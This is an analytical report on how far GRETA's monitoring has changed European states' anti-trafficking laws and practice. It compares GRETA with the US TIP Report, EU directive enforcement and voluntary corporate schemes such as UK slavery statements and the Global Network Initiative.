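More recent figures on forced criminality suggest that some states make little effort to find victims. GRETA reports that criminal exploitation affected 25,201 of the 65,712 possible victims referred in the United Kingdom between 2021 and 2024, some of whom were also exploited for labour. Romania identified 10 such victims out of 2,662 between 2020 and 2024, and Slovakia identified 2 out of 207 between 2020 and 2023. GRETA doubts that differences in crime patterns fully explain the gap. It notes that the countries that find many such victims have also researched the problem and drawn up policies on it.

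The record on convictions is less encouraging. After the second round, GRETA still saw a large gap between the number of victims identified and the number of traffickers convicted. In the third, it again criticised low numbers of prosecutions and convictions in many states. Both rose in Montenegro, however, after police and prosecutors set up a joint team at the end of 2018, and Portugal also reported increases.

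In the Netherlands, by contrast, investigations, prosecutions and convictions for labour trafficking have fallen since 2015. The Council of Europe attributes this to the Dutch Supreme Court's narrower reading of the law, which required proof that the accused intended to exploit the victim. A government that accepts GRETA's advice on such a point may still be unable to tell its judges how to interpret the law.

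### The United Kingdom over four rounds

The United Kingdom made reforms early and then passed laws that GRETA openly opposed. After GRETA's first report, the UK raised its penalties for trafficking and, through the Modern Slavery Act 2015, gave victims a defence for offences their traffickers had forced them to commit.

In the second round, GRETA asked the United Kingdom to act on eight issues, but it used a full "urge" only for help for child victims. Most of the later entries in this table come from the Council of Europe's account of the third round and from GRETA's report for 2025.

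| What GRETA urged the UK to improve | What followed |
|---|---|
| Help for child victims | The government funds Catch22, an NGO that supports young people exploited by criminals |
| Identification of child victims | Northern Ireland produced a toolkit for professionals and appointed a specialist officer |
| Help for victims in general | In the third round, victims still faced long waits for psychological help |
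| Recovery and reflection period | The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 wrote the period into law, with exceptions |
| Legal assistance and free legal aid | In the third round, legal aid was means-tested and did not cover advice before an official referral |
| Compensation from traffickers | In the third round, the cost of suing was still a significant barrier |
| Compensation from the state | In the third round, victims still had to prove a physical injury or a diagnosable psychiatric one |
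| Safe return to the home country | The third round had no separate heading for this |

None of the eight is a clear success. There was some progress on children and on the recovery period, but the obstacles to legal aid and compensation remained in the third round. Many lawyers would not take immigration cases that involved trafficking, because the cases took too long and it was unclear whether legal aid would cover the work.

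The statutory defence was an achievement, but it has large gaps. The 2015 Act lists more than 100 offences for which victims cannot use it. For other offences, the prosecution must disprove a defendant's claim to be a victim. If the prosecution fails, an adult defendant must still prove that the trafficking compelled them to commit the offence, and that a reasonable person in their position would have had no realistic alternative. In the third round, GRETA urged the government to ensure that this burden did not seriously hinder use of the defence. GRETA also found that police and immigration officers often failed to recognise victims, so in many cases it emerged only at sentencing that the defendant was a victim.

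GRETA adopted its fourth report on the United Kingdom in 2025 and published it in May 2026. By then Northern Ireland had extended its own version of the defence to drug offences, but the long list of exclusions in the 2015 Act remained. GRETA had also heard that children were often denied the defence because they had supposedly agreed to commit the offence. The law does not require proof that a child was compelled, as the Court of Appeal reminded a lower court in 2023. Because criminal exploitation is now so common among referred victims, these gaps probably affect far more people than they did in 2015.

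Meanwhile, immigration policy was moving towards less protection for victims. The 2022 Act that wrote the recovery period into law also allowed the authorities to withhold protection from possible victims they considered a threat to public order. In 2023, the government proposed the Illegal Migration Bill, which would treat victims who had entered the country irregularly as such a threat and exclude them from the national system for identifying and supporting victims.

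GRETA responded to the bill before its next evaluation. It discussed the bill at a meeting that began on 27 March 2023 and published a statement two days later, warning of "a significant step backwards". In April it sent written evidence to a parliamentary committee. Parliament passed the bill in July. It has since repealed most of the Act, but only after a change of government.

GRETA responded about as quickly and clearly as it could, and it had no further formal step that could have stopped the bill. One contested law in one country cannot establish how governments usually respond, but it suggests that GRETA has little influence when a government has made the opposite policy a political priority.

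### Why governments leave recommendations undone

As GRETA's president, Helga Gayer gave reasons why states had not fully carried out its recommendations. Of these, lack of political will best fits the British bill, because Parliament chose that policy knowing GRETA's objections.

In other countries, funding explains much of how far states have followed GRETA's recommendations. The Netherlands gives victims a free lawyer, but pays the lawyers a lump sum that does not match the work or cover travel to clients. This has reportedly left fewer lawyers available. In Bulgaria, the budget of the national anti-trafficking commission grew by almost 190% in 2024, to about €486,000. GRETA counts this as progress, but according to press coverage of its 2025 report on Bulgaria, it was still concerned that funding was insufficient.

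Money and priorities are also hard to separate. In her introduction to the Council of Europe's report for 2023, Gayer wrote that governments faced new and sometimes competing priorities, which left fewer people and less money for anti-trafficking work.

In France, GRETA pressed a government that had simply fallen behind. France's first national action plan ended in 2016, and by early 2019 it still had no successor. According to the Council of Europe, GRETA sent representatives to Paris that February for talks with several ministries, NGOs and trade unions. The government presented a new plan in October. GRETA may have sped up the plan, but officials had told its representatives in February that they were already working on it.

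### A shelter for men in Moldova

Moldova clearly acted on the call in GRETA's third report for centres for male trafficking victims. Most shelters in Europe were designed for women, so men had few places to go. In February 2021, Moldova's social assistance agency and the International Organization for Migration opened a shelter for men in Chișinău, the capital. It occupies part of a centre for elderly and disabled people and has room for up to ten men.

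The shelter is a better result than an amended law because victims can use it, but it is small. Moldova identified 935 victims between 2020 and 2024. That figure does not separate men from women, so it is hard to judge whether ten places are enough.

The timing leaves some doubt about GRETA's part in the shelter's opening. GRETA's final report was due for adoption in October 2020, only four months before the shelter opened, so Moldova and its partner may already have been planning it. But GRETA had visited the country in September 2019, and the government would have seen a draft of the report, so GRETA could also have influenced the decision before the final version was adopted.

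### Can GRETA's success stories be trusted?

The story of the shelter comes from the "practical impact" section of GRETA's annual report. The Council of Europe has also published two booklets of such examples. The later one, *Practical impact of GRETA's monitoring work* (2024), has an entry for each of the 43 states on which GRETA had adopted more than one evaluation report. It is a useful guide to what changed and when, and readers can check many of the laws it cites.

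The booklet is much less useful for judging how often GRETA succeeds. The Council of Europe says that the examples are a selection, and the booklet does not compare them with the recommendations each state ignored. A government that acted on three recommendations out of thirty could therefore have an entry much like that of one that acted on all thirty. The booklet includes examples of action from every state, but this mainly shows that no state ignored GRETA completely.

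What counts as impact also varies. Moldova opened a shelter. After GRETA urged Austria to address trafficking in agriculture, Austria, by GRETA's account, held three working-group meetings on the subject, set up a sub-group and took part in a European campaign for seasonal workers. GRETA urged Albania to secure more convictions, and the Council of Europe lists as a result a task force to analyse closed and unsolved cases. Austria's and Albania's measures may have been sensible first steps, but they don't show that farms became safer or that more traffickers were convicted.

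The larger difficulty is that a change can follow a recommendation without being caused by it. The earlier booklet, also called *Practical impact of GRETA's monitoring work* (2019), presents Austria's higher penalties for trafficking simply as a follow-up to GRETA's recommendations. In 2024, the Council of Europe said that Austria had also made the change to implement a European Union directive on trafficking. EU members must implement such directives, so Austria might well have raised its penalties without GRETA. GRETA had asked only that Austria examine whether its penalties were dissuasive enough.

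The 2024 booklet is generally more careful on this point. The Council of Europe still calls GRETA's monitoring "an integral contributing factor to all these changes", but it also stresses pressure from parliaments, national human rights institutions, NGOs and other international organisations. These groups often use GRETA's reports to make their case, which makes GRETA's own contribution harder to measure.

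Some of the Council of Europe's entries include a more likely cause of the change than GRETA's recommendation. One of its Belgian examples is a 2014 law that gave legal guardians to unaccompanied children from other European countries. GRETA had recommended this, but according to the same entry, the law followed a judgment of Belgium's Constitutional Court.

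## Did GRETA's reports cause the changes, and would sanctions have added anything?

GRETA probably caused some of the reforms that followed its reports, but the evidence does not show how many. The European Union, the US State Department and several United Nations bodies were pressing the same governments to make similar changes. The best evidence on whether monitoring changes anti-trafficking laws concerns the State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report (TIP Report), which grades governments and can lead to aid cuts.

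### Many pressures on the same governments

In 2011 the EU adopted a directive on trafficking, which member states had to write into national law by 6 April 2013. It covers many of the subjects GRETA examines, including help for victims, compensation and non-punishment. The EU strengthened it with amendments that entered into force on 14 July 2024, according to the European Migration Network (EMN, 2025).

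Every two years, the European Commission, the EU's executive, reports on progress against trafficking. Manavalan found that the Commission took account of GRETA's reports when it wrote its first report and reached many of the same conclusions. A government that acts to satisfy the Commission may therefore be following GRETA's advice indirectly.

UN bodies called for similar changes. In 2016 GRETA told Romania to do more to train its labour inspectors to recognise trafficking victims, and the UN committee on discrimination against women gave the same advice in 2017. The UN's special rapporteur on trafficking repeatedly promoted the non-punishment of victims, and the General Assembly took up the principle in a resolution.

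These influences are hard to separate in the ten states that adopted a non-punishment provision after their first GRETA evaluation. Five of them (Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia and the United Kingdom) were EU members at the time, and four (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and North Macedonia) hoped to join. Only Andorra was neither a member nor trying to become one.

EU law cannot be the whole explanation, though. The directive also binds Austria, Croatia, France and the Netherlands, but GRETA lists none of them as having a specific provision. GRETA's preference for a written rule may explain why some states adopted one.

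Andorra adopted its first national action plan against trafficking in March 2021, and *15 Years of Monitoring Human Trafficking* (Pingen, 2025) lists the plan among the measures that followed GRETA's recommendations. EU pressure is a less likely explanation for this plan than for the changes in the other nine states. But Andorra is tiny, and one country cannot show how much GRETA influences the rest.

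The American and European monitors also tend to criticise the same states. In *Quantitative indices for anti-human trafficking policies*, Van Dijk and Klerx-Van Mierlo (2014) turned GRETA's reports into numerical scores and compared them with scores based on the TIP Report. They found a "moderately strong correlation", which they took as support for the validity of both. This agreement is reassuring because the two organisations use different procedures, but it also makes it harder to attribute changes to GRETA's reports, since a state that GRETA criticises will often have received similar criticism from the United States.

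Neither this comparison nor Manavalan's thesis isolates GRETA's effect. Manavalan examined six countries' laws and official reports, which cannot show what those countries would have done without GRETA. Manavalan also wrote that researchers had neglected the work of anti-trafficking monitors, and called for more studies of their impact.

Such a study would be difficult because almost every comparable European state has joined the Convention, but it could use the order in which GRETA evaluated them. GRETA finished its first report on Slovakia in 2011, while the Czech Republic joined the Convention so late that its first questionnaire was not due until 2019. For most of the years in between, both countries were subject to the EU directive and the TIP Report, but only Slovakia had a GRETA report to answer. The two were a single country until 1993, so comparing them would be a reasonable start,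 though a reliable answer would need more than one pair of states.

### What happened when countries entered the TIP Report

The State Department has published the TIP Report every year since 2001. Tier 1 is for countries that meet the standards in US law, Tier 2 is for those that fall short but are making significant efforts to meet them, and Tier 3 is for those that fall short and are not making such efforts. In 2004 the department added a watch list for countries near the bottom of Tier 2.

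The State Department's first trafficking report covered only about 80 countries. Until 2009, the department included a country only if it had reliable evidence of significant trafficking there, which it defined as at least 100 cases. The excluded countries gave researchers a large ungraded group for comparison, which they lack for GRETA.

The political scientists Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), used that group to test whether the report led countries to criminalise trafficking. They counted a country only if its law covered every form of trafficking of men, women and children, for both sex and labour, and set minimum sentences of three to five years. Their data ran from 2000 to 2011, and 107 of the 160 countries in the main analysis criminalised trafficking during that period.

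They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the chance that a country without such a law will pass one in a given year. That chance is

h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline shared by all countries and each x is a feature of the country, such as whether it appears in the TIP Report. The hazard ratio for a feature is exp(b). A ratio of 2 means that the feature goes with double the chance in any given year.

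| Position in the TIP Report | Chance of criminalising in a given year, compared with a country not in the report |
|---|---|
| In the report, any grade | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times (statistically weak) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The first fall to the watch list or below had no clear effect in the following year, but by the third year it had roughly doubled the chance of a new law. The delay is plausible because a ministry has to draft a bill and get it through parliament.

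Some governments cared about their grades. When the United States raised Pakistan from the watch list, Pakistan's interior ministry credited its minister in a press release and said the upgrade had improved the country's standing in the world.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

Fewer than 10% of states had criminalised trafficking when the United States started monitoring it, and about 70% had a little over a decade later. To separate the US report's effect from this wider trend, Kelley and Simmons controlled for whether a country had ratified the UN's 2000 trafficking protocol, which requires its parties to criminalise trafficking, and for how many of its neighbours had already changed their laws. Both made a new law more likely, but the effect of being in the US report remained.

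They also asked whether the State Department chose countries that were about to act anyway. It usually did not. Countries on the watch list or in Tier 3 tended to have worse civil liberties and more corruption than others, and countries with worse civil liberties were slower to criminalise trafficking. But the department did choose at least one such country, Jordan, which it downgraded to the watch list to speed up a law that Jordan had been slow to finish.

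Another worry is that the department included countries with better information, and a government that keeps good records may also be better at passing laws. This explanation is less likely because Kelley and Simmons controlled for missing data and found that countries missing more data were, if anything, slightly quicker to criminalise.

The result for Tier 1 is harder to interpret. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these countries acted to protect their good reputation. But their governments may also take trafficking seriously, and might have passed the laws without a grade. Australia, for instance, was in Tier 1 for two years before it fully criminalised trafficking in 2006. If willing governments account for some of the effect in Tier 1, they may account for some of the average effect too.

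In an earlier working draft, *From Scrutiny to Shame* (2012), Kelley and Simmons tried to deal with selection more directly by using instrumental variables. An instrument here is something that affects whether a country is in the TIP Report but has no other connection with whether it criminalises trafficking. They used the size of the economy and the amount of missing data. The method gave a large effect for 2002, the year after the first report, but for several later years it implied that entering the report raised a country's chance of having a law by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Missing data was also related to criminalisation in one of their models, so it was a doubtful instrument. These estimates add little to the main analysis.

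Kelley and Simmons (2015) accept that their statistics cannot prove causation, but their results make it likely that the report influenced some governments, because the pattern holds across many different checks and fits what officials said at the time.

### How much of this carries over to GRETA?

GRETA gives no overall grade and keeps no list of the worst performers. Its reports probably resemble a Tier 2 rating most closely, since they mix praise and criticism without putting the country below any visible line. The evidence is weakest for Tier 2. Kelley and Simmons report that the effect holds when they compare countries outside the report with those in Tiers 1 and 2 together. But with Tier 2 alone, the estimated effect is less than double and could be due to chance.

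Grades also attract news coverage. The State Department releases all its ratings at once each summer, and Kelley and Simmons found that a very high or very low rating made a country more likely to appear in a major news story about trafficking. GRETA publishes its reports one country at a time throughout the year, and a journalist has to read a long document to learn how serious the criticism is. Kelley and Simmons left open the most important question for GRETA, which is whether governments respond more to numbers than to words alone.

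The results held when Kelley and Simmons removed EU members, which shows that EU law did not produce them but also means that the evidence comes largely from states outside the Convention. The data end in 2011, when GRETA was only finishing its first reports.

Finally, the study measures whether countries criminalised trafficking, which Kelley and Simmons chose because it is fairly objective and easy to date. They did not test whether police used the new laws or whether victims received help, and GRETA's record is much weaker in both areas than on legislation.

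### Was it the grade or the money?

After Honduras received a Tier 2 rating in 2004, the newspaper El Heraldo urged the government to improve its policies, citing both the risk of losing American cooperation and the government's legal and moral obligations. When a study finds that the TIP Report had an effect, either motive may explain it.

The threat of losing aid has been real but limited. From 2003, the United States could penalise Tier 3 countries by withholding some kinds of aid and opposing loans to them from international institutions. Kelley and Simmons counted 122 presidential decisions about these countries. The president let the sanctions go ahead in 25 cases, mostly against Cuba, North Korea, Burma and Iran. He waived them fully in 36 cases and partly in 34, and spared the country because it had improved in the other 27. Only about half of the sanctioned countries lost any aid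 in the following year.

To separate the effect of shame from the threat of losing money, Kelley and Simmons looked at countries with little or no money to lose. Countries on the watch list or in Tier 3 that received no American aid were still about twice as likely to criminalise trafficking as countries with better grades. The result was similar for low-graded countries whose sanctions the president had waived. So a bad grade seems to push countries to criminalise trafficking even when no money is at stake.

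They also looked at the years before sanctions could begin and found that a Tier 3 rating raised the chance of a new law more than fivefold. This is a less convincing test of shame alone, because the US law of 2000 already provided for sanctions, so a government in Tier 3 in 2002 could anticipate them.

American aid seemed to strengthen the effect of a low grade. Countries that received more aid were slower to criminalise trafficking if they had no low grade, but more likely to pass a new law if they had one. This is the best sign in the study that a material threat adds something to criticism. In their 2015 article, Kelley and Simmons tested a similar combination of aid and simply being in the report, and the result narrowly missed even a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

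The draft reports no significant effect from sanctions that the United States actually imposed, but this does not mean that sanctions fail. One model estimated that a sanctioned country was 2.3 times as likely to criminalise, with a margin of error running from about two thirds as likely to eight times as likely. Most of the sanctioned governments were already hostile to Washington, so their responses are weak evidence of how Romania or Britain would respond to a penalty.

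### What happens when a grade matters too much

A government can seek a better grade by changing its policies or by asking allies in the US government for help. According to Manavalan, Reuters reporters found that in 2015 a group of officials from across the US government had raised the grades of 11 politically important countries above where the State Department's own trafficking office had placed them. In 2016 the United States raised Thailand's grade when it wanted support in Southeast Asia against China, although that year's report still described widespread forced labour in the Thai seafood industry.

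The draft by Kelley and Simmons contains statistical evidence of the same bias. Among countries in Tier 2 or on the watch list, those that voted more often with the United States at the UN were less likely to be on the watch list. Kelley and Simmons concluded that the US government was more inclined to protect its friends than to use its influence over them.

Bias may also help explain why Van Dijk and Klerx-Van Mierlo found that most European states did better on scores based on the TIP Report than on those based on GRETA's reports. The gap could also arise without bias, because the two monitors apply different standards and GRETA looks closely at subjects, such as compensation, where European states do badly.

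GRETA has less reason to favour powerful countries, because its members have no trade deal or military alliance to protect and no aid depends on what they write. If a GRETA report could trigger a large penalty, governments would have more to gain from influencing who sits on GRETA and how it words its findings. GRETA might then have more power over states but produce less reliable reports.

Another weakness of the American system is that governments may feel little pressure to improve once they are safely above the lowest grade. The State Department put Romania in Tier 3, the lowest grade, in 2001, raised it to Tier 2 in 2002 and kept it there in every report up to 2017, although help for victims remained inadequate. Romania is only one country, but its record fits the general finding that the lowest grades have the strongest effect.

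### A trafficking law backed by penalties

The EU directive offers a second comparison, because it applies to many of the states GRETA evaluates and is backed by sanctions. If a state fails to write it into national law, the Commission can take the state to court, and the court can impose financial penalties. Even so, Manavalan reports that half of the member states missed the April 2013 deadline for passing the necessary measures and telling the Commission about them.

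The Commission then started formal proceedings. The late governments later notified their measures, and Manavalan treats this as evidence that the procedure works. But the delays forced the Commission to postpone its assessment until December 2016, and even then it could not include Germany.

When the Commission did assess the new laws, it found significant room for improvement in help for victims, compensation and non-punishment. GRETA was criticising many states for the same things. The threat of court proceedings had apparently led states to pass laws sooner than they otherwise would have, but it had not solved the problems that arise after a law is passed.

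This is not quite a fair test of penalties, because the Commission was pursuing states for missing or late legislation, not for leaving a shelter without staff or a victim without compensation. Those failures would be much harder to prove than a missing law, because a court would have to decide how many uncompensated victims or untrained police officers amount to a breach.

Enforcers also tend to apply penalties selectively. Manavalan cites research finding that before 2009 the Commission typically brought cases it expected to win, and that some countries still broke EU rules regularly. In 2004, France and Germany blocked enforcement of the rules that support the euro. The Commission prefers to keep talking to a state that has fallen behind, much as GRETA does, and treats penalties as a last resort.

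### Three other ways to review governments

GRECO (the Group of States against Corruption), the Council of Europe's expert review body on corruption, comes closer than GRETA to grading states, also without punishing them. After an evaluation, it checks each recommendation and publishes whether the state has carried it out fully, partly or not at all, so anyone can add up the results and compare governments. GRETA could do the same without any new power to punish, and the TIP evidence suggests that a simple, comparable result would get more attention.

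The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, goes further and sanctions countries by blacklisting them. Kelley and Simmons suggest that such lists may work through financial markets, by making banks and investors wary of a country, which harms its government even if no other government punishes it. Trafficking policy has no comparable market pressure, because a bank has little reason to charge a government more for loans when trafficking victims there cannot get a lawyer.

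At the other extreme, the UN trafficking protocol went for years without a proper review system. Van Dijk and Klerx-Van Mierlo noted in *Revisiting the Link between Corruption Prevalence and Implementation Failure in Anti-Trafficking Policies* (2013) that 147 states had ratified the protocol but had not managed to agree on how to monitor it. They quoted a UN official who saw progress in ratification but "less evidence of its effective implementation". Governments passed laws in the early years and then made less progress on prosecution and prevention.

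The parties to the UN's organised crime convention, to which the protocol belongs, considered copying GRETA. In 2008 they discussed the advantages of its design, including independent experts and the chance for governments to respond to a draft. They looked at it again before settling on peer review, in which governments assess each other. Manavalan says they chose this because they wanted governments to be closely involved in the process and its results. The protocol's weak record counts in favour of GRETA's visits and independence, though the protocol also covers many poorer countries where progress would have been slower under any system.

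### How a report can work without a penalty

Kelley and Simmons describe several ways monitoring could influence a government that faces no material threat. Critics at home can use the findings, officials may want to protect their reputations, and answering questions can make ministries collect information they never had. GRETA's record contains plausible examples of most of these, and also of influence through a human rights court in the same organisation, which the TIP Report lacks.

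Pingen writes that the European Court of Human Rights increasingly cites GRETA's reports, and gives the 2024 judgments against Spain and Slovakia as examples. A government can ignore a finding when GRETA publishes it, but the finding may later become part of the Court's reasoning in a binding judgment against that government. These citations are probably GRETA's closest link to formal enforcement.

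This route works only for some problems. A victim must first bring a case, usually after trying the national courts, and the Court rules on what happened to that person. It cannot simply order a state to carry out all of GRETA's recommendations. When a judgment cites a GRETA report, that does not show that the judges would have decided differently without it.

NGOs can use GRETA to make a government answer them, as Greek organisations did over the closed centre on Samos. The government's answer was poor, but the organisations might not have got one without GRETA.

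NGOs could have had a stronger role. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly proposed letting them submit formal complaints to GRETA when a state applied the Convention badly, but the final treaty did not include this. Manavalan also cites the researcher Julia Planitzer, who argued that GRETA should publish its draft reports so that NGOs could give it more focused evidence.

Officials who already want a reform can use a GRETA report against colleagues who do not. Hungary adopted an anti-trafficking strategy for 2020 to 2023 with its own budget, which GRETA had previously found lacking. An official could have shown GRETA's criticism to the finance ministry, though there is no public evidence of this. GRETA's 2019 visit to Paris may have similarly helped French officials with their overdue action plan.

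Researchers can hardly see this channel, because a minister would rather take credit for a reform than attribute it to foreign experts, and an official who used GRETA to win an internal argument is unlikely to say so.

Some governments also need practical help. Moldova opened its shelter for men with the International Organization for Migration, and the Council of Europe has staff who work on co-operation projects alongside those who evaluate states. GRETA's report can show what is missing, and a partner can then pay for it or help run it. The effect of the recommendation is then hard to separate from the effect of the help, which may well have mattered more.

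### Are governments unable or unwilling?

Whether sanctions would have helped depends on why governments fail to comply. Two articles set out the main positions. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they join, and fail mostly because the treaty is unclear, they lack the capacity, or change takes time. They therefore recommended discussing problems openly and providing help. GRETA's whole procedure fits this view.

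George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most governments comply with most treaties, but thought this was because many treaties ask governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it requires governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper a treaty is, the more a government can gain by breaking it, and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

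Manavalan largely agrees with the first view and writes that failure to follow anti-trafficking rules is rarely due to a lack of political will, especially in democracies that value their reputation. States seldom take part in trafficking themselves, and experts often disagree about what works. Manavalan found that stigma, discrimination and a lack of technical capacity stopped laws from working in the Czech Republic and Romania.

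Romania, for example, promised more than it delivered. The Committee of the Parties endorsed GRETA's 2012 advice on giving victims the help that Romanian law guaranteed, but GRETA had to repeat it in 2016. An aid cut or a fine in the meantime would not have helped Romania train social workers, and might have left less money for shelters.

But lack of capacity does not explain why rich countries don't follow some of GRETA's recommendations. The Netherlands can afford to pay lawyers properly for representing trafficking victims. Britain can afford to provide psychological help faster, and a lack of money did not force Parliament to pass the Illegal Migration Act over GRETA's objections. These governments had other priorities, or wanted something that conflicted with the Convention.

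Corruption fits neither category well. A government may sincerely want to stop trafficking while some of its border guards or police officers take money from traffickers. Van Dijk and Klerx-Van Mierlo found that countries with more corruption had consistently worse anti-trafficking policies. They argued that, if the link is real, governments and international organisations should put more effort into fighting corruption among the officials concerned rather than training and awareness campaigns.

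The link is weaker evidence than it may appear. Corrupt countries are often poor, and an earlier study they cite found that income was almost as closely related to a country's TIP grade as corruption was. Corruption was also more closely linked to failures of prevention and victim protection than to failures of prosecution, though they had expected the opposite because traffickers bribe police and judges to avoid trial. Corruption may therefore partly be a sign of a weak state, which would again support the argument about capacity.

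On balance, the evidence favours Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's account of where states fail to comply. European states have been fairly willing to pass criminal laws, which cost little and which many of them wanted anyway. They have done much worse on compensation, legal aid and protection for migrants, where the Convention requires them to spend money or give up some control over immigration. GRETA's reports seem to have had the least influence on these more demanding obligations.

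The evidence for their remedy is weaker. The TIP Report and the EU directive both suggest that stronger pressure can speed up legislation, though much of the TIP Report's effect came from a bad grade. Neither provides good evidence that penalties improve the treatment of victims. A clear public grade would probably have been more useful to GRETA than a small fine, at least for getting laws passed.

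Only a very large penalty could have changed British immigration policy. If penalties that large had been proposed when the Convention was negotiated, some governments might have refused to join or insisted on weaker obligations. GRETA can visit and report on 48 states partly because they accepted a system without penalties.

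## How have companies in other industries responded to reviews without sanctions?

GRETA reviews governments, and companies may react to criticism differently. A company has competitors, insurers and customers, and it can usually leave a voluntary scheme more easily than a government can leave a treaty. Direct evidence on companies comes from the UK's law on slavery statements, the Global Network Initiative's assessments of technology companies, and the inspections of American nuclear plants by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

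All of these schemes carry some possible sanction. UK ministers can take a company to court, the Global Network Initiative can expel a member, and a poor nuclear rating can raise a company's insurance bill. But companies have had much more reason to take some of these threats seriously than others, which makes the schemes useful to compare.

### Slavery statements in Britain

Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, the same act that gave British trafficking victims their defence, covers any company or partnership that does business in the UK, supplies goods or services and has an annual turnover of at least £36 million. Linklaters' *ESG Quick Guide UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 modern slavery statements* (2026) explains that each must publish a statement every financial year on what it has done to keep slavery and trafficking out of its business and supply chains. The board must approve the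 statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage.

The Act does not specify what the statement must cover. Government guidance suggests six topics, but a company may ignore them. It can even comply by declaring that it has taken no steps, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Modern Slavery Act 2015 (Transparency in Supply Chains) Regulations 2015 PIR* (2025) points out. The law also provides no outside check on whether a statement is true. So section 54 is more a test of publicity than of review. The hope was that companies would compete to look better, in a "race to the top".

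If a company publishes nothing, the Home Secretary can ask a court for an injunction ordering it to comply. No Home Secretary has done so. In December 2024 the UK government told a House of Lords committee that this was because injunctions cost taxpayers money and compliance was hard to assess under the existing law. An injunction would achieve little anyway, since a company could satisfy the court with a page of generalities. As of August 2026, there had never been any enforcement action, according to DLA Piper's *UK modern slavery reporting* (2026).

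Many companies have ignored the duty to report. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* estimated in its 2019 report on supply chains that over a third of eligible firms were not complying. Businesses and civil society broadly agreed that this was because there were no penalties and companies were confused about what they had to report. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021) drew on more than 16,000 statements assessed by the centre, a non-governmental organisation. Its full review found that 60% of the companies covered by the law were reporting. Both figures are estimates, but they show no sign of improvement between 2019 and 2021.

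Still, a majority of companies obeyed a law that nobody was enforcing, which fits the view that many organisations follow rules simply because they are rules. But publishing a statement costs little, while looking for forced labour among a supplier's suppliers is expensive and may uncover problems the company would rather not find.

The UK government has run a voluntary online registry of modern slavery statements since 2021. Organisations tick the topics their own statements cover, so the figures in *Data about the modern slavery statement registry* don't measure quality, but they show which topic companies most often leave out. Under the guidance, companies should report how effective their measures have been, judged against performance indicators.

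| Registry year | Organisations covering supply chains | Organisations covering performance indicators | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,198 | 7,743 | 76% |
| 2023 | 11,000 | 8,456 | 77% |
| 2024 | 13,028 | 9,473 | 73% |
| 2025 | 13,506 | 7,628 | 56% |
| 2026 | 11,956 | 6,905 | 58% |

The sharp drop in 2025 may have occurred because companies read the question more strictly after the Home Office updated its guidance that year. But even in the best year, almost a quarter of the organisations that described their supply chains did not claim to report whether their efforts worked. GRETA has similar trouble getting governments to supply evidence that their measures work, even though it sends them a questionnaire that asks for it.

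Section 54 can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. The registry's explanatory text warns that a company that finds no signs of forced labour may have weak checks. But if a company finds signs and reports them, campaigners and customers can hold that against it. The Lords committee was similarly worried that suppliers might fear being excluded from public contracts if they found slavery and admitted it.

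### Eleven years to reach a fine

Official reviewers have mostly concluded that section 54 is too weak. The Lords committee called the statements inconsistent and wanted proportionate sanctions. It said there were many ways to enforce the law, but "the current approach of no enforcement is not one of them". In July 2025, according to Linklaters, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law had not kept goods linked to forced labour off the market. It went further than the Lords committee, recommending a duty on companies to investigate and address abuses.

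The Home Office was more positive about its own regulations accompanying section 54. Its review recommended keeping them, and the Regulatory Policy Committee accepted in October 2025 that the evidence supported this. But that evidence came from a survey of a small number of stakeholders, so it does little to show that the law has changed what companies do. The two conclusions are also compatible, since a weak duty can be worth keeping while Parliament works on a stronger one.

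In 2020 the UK government committed to making the topics compulsory, setting a single deadline and requiring publication on the registry. The Queen's Speech of 2022 included a Modern Slavery Bill, but the changes never became law. The current attempt to change the law is in the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

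The bill would make companies cover set topics and require whoever signs a statement to declare it accurate. It would also extend the duty to larger public authorities. Fines could reach £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater. However, *Strengthening transparency in supply chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, from the legal research institute BIICL, notes that ministers would first have to make regulations to impose them. Companies would still have no duty to investigate their suppliers, so a company could avoid a fine by reporting accurately that it does very little.

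### How the Global Network Initiative assesses technology companies

Unlike section 54, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) provides for reviews of companies' internal practices. Technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors founded it in 2008 to deal with government demands that threaten free expression or privacy, such as an order to block a website or hand over a user's messages. Companies join voluntarily and accept a set of principles. Every two to three years, an outside assessor examines how each company applies them.

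The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* sets out the rules for assessors. GNI's board, on which all four groups sit, accredits the organisations that may do the work. An assessor must confirm that it is free of certain ties that could compromise its independence, such as a non-disclosure agreement. For a year after an assessment, the people who carried it out may not seek or accept a job with the company. GRETA's rules keep members out of evaluations of their own countries, but GNI's ban on later employment addresses a temptation more common in business.

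An assessor studies a company's internal policies and procedures, then examines specific cases to see how staff applied them. The cases matter because a company can have a good procedure for reviewing police requests that its staff skip when the police are in a hurry. In the 2021/2022 cycle, assessors of 11 companies held 114 interviews and examined 88 cases and thousands of pages of documents, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). That is about ten interviews and eight cases per company, and some of the companies handle thousands of government requests a year.

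Before the report reaches GNI's reviewers, the company can correct factual errors and propose revisions and redactions. As with GRETA's drafts, mistakes that make the party under review look good are therefore more likely to remain than those that make it look bad. But GNI's reviewers include human rights groups and academics, who see far more of the report than any NGO sees of a GRETA draft.

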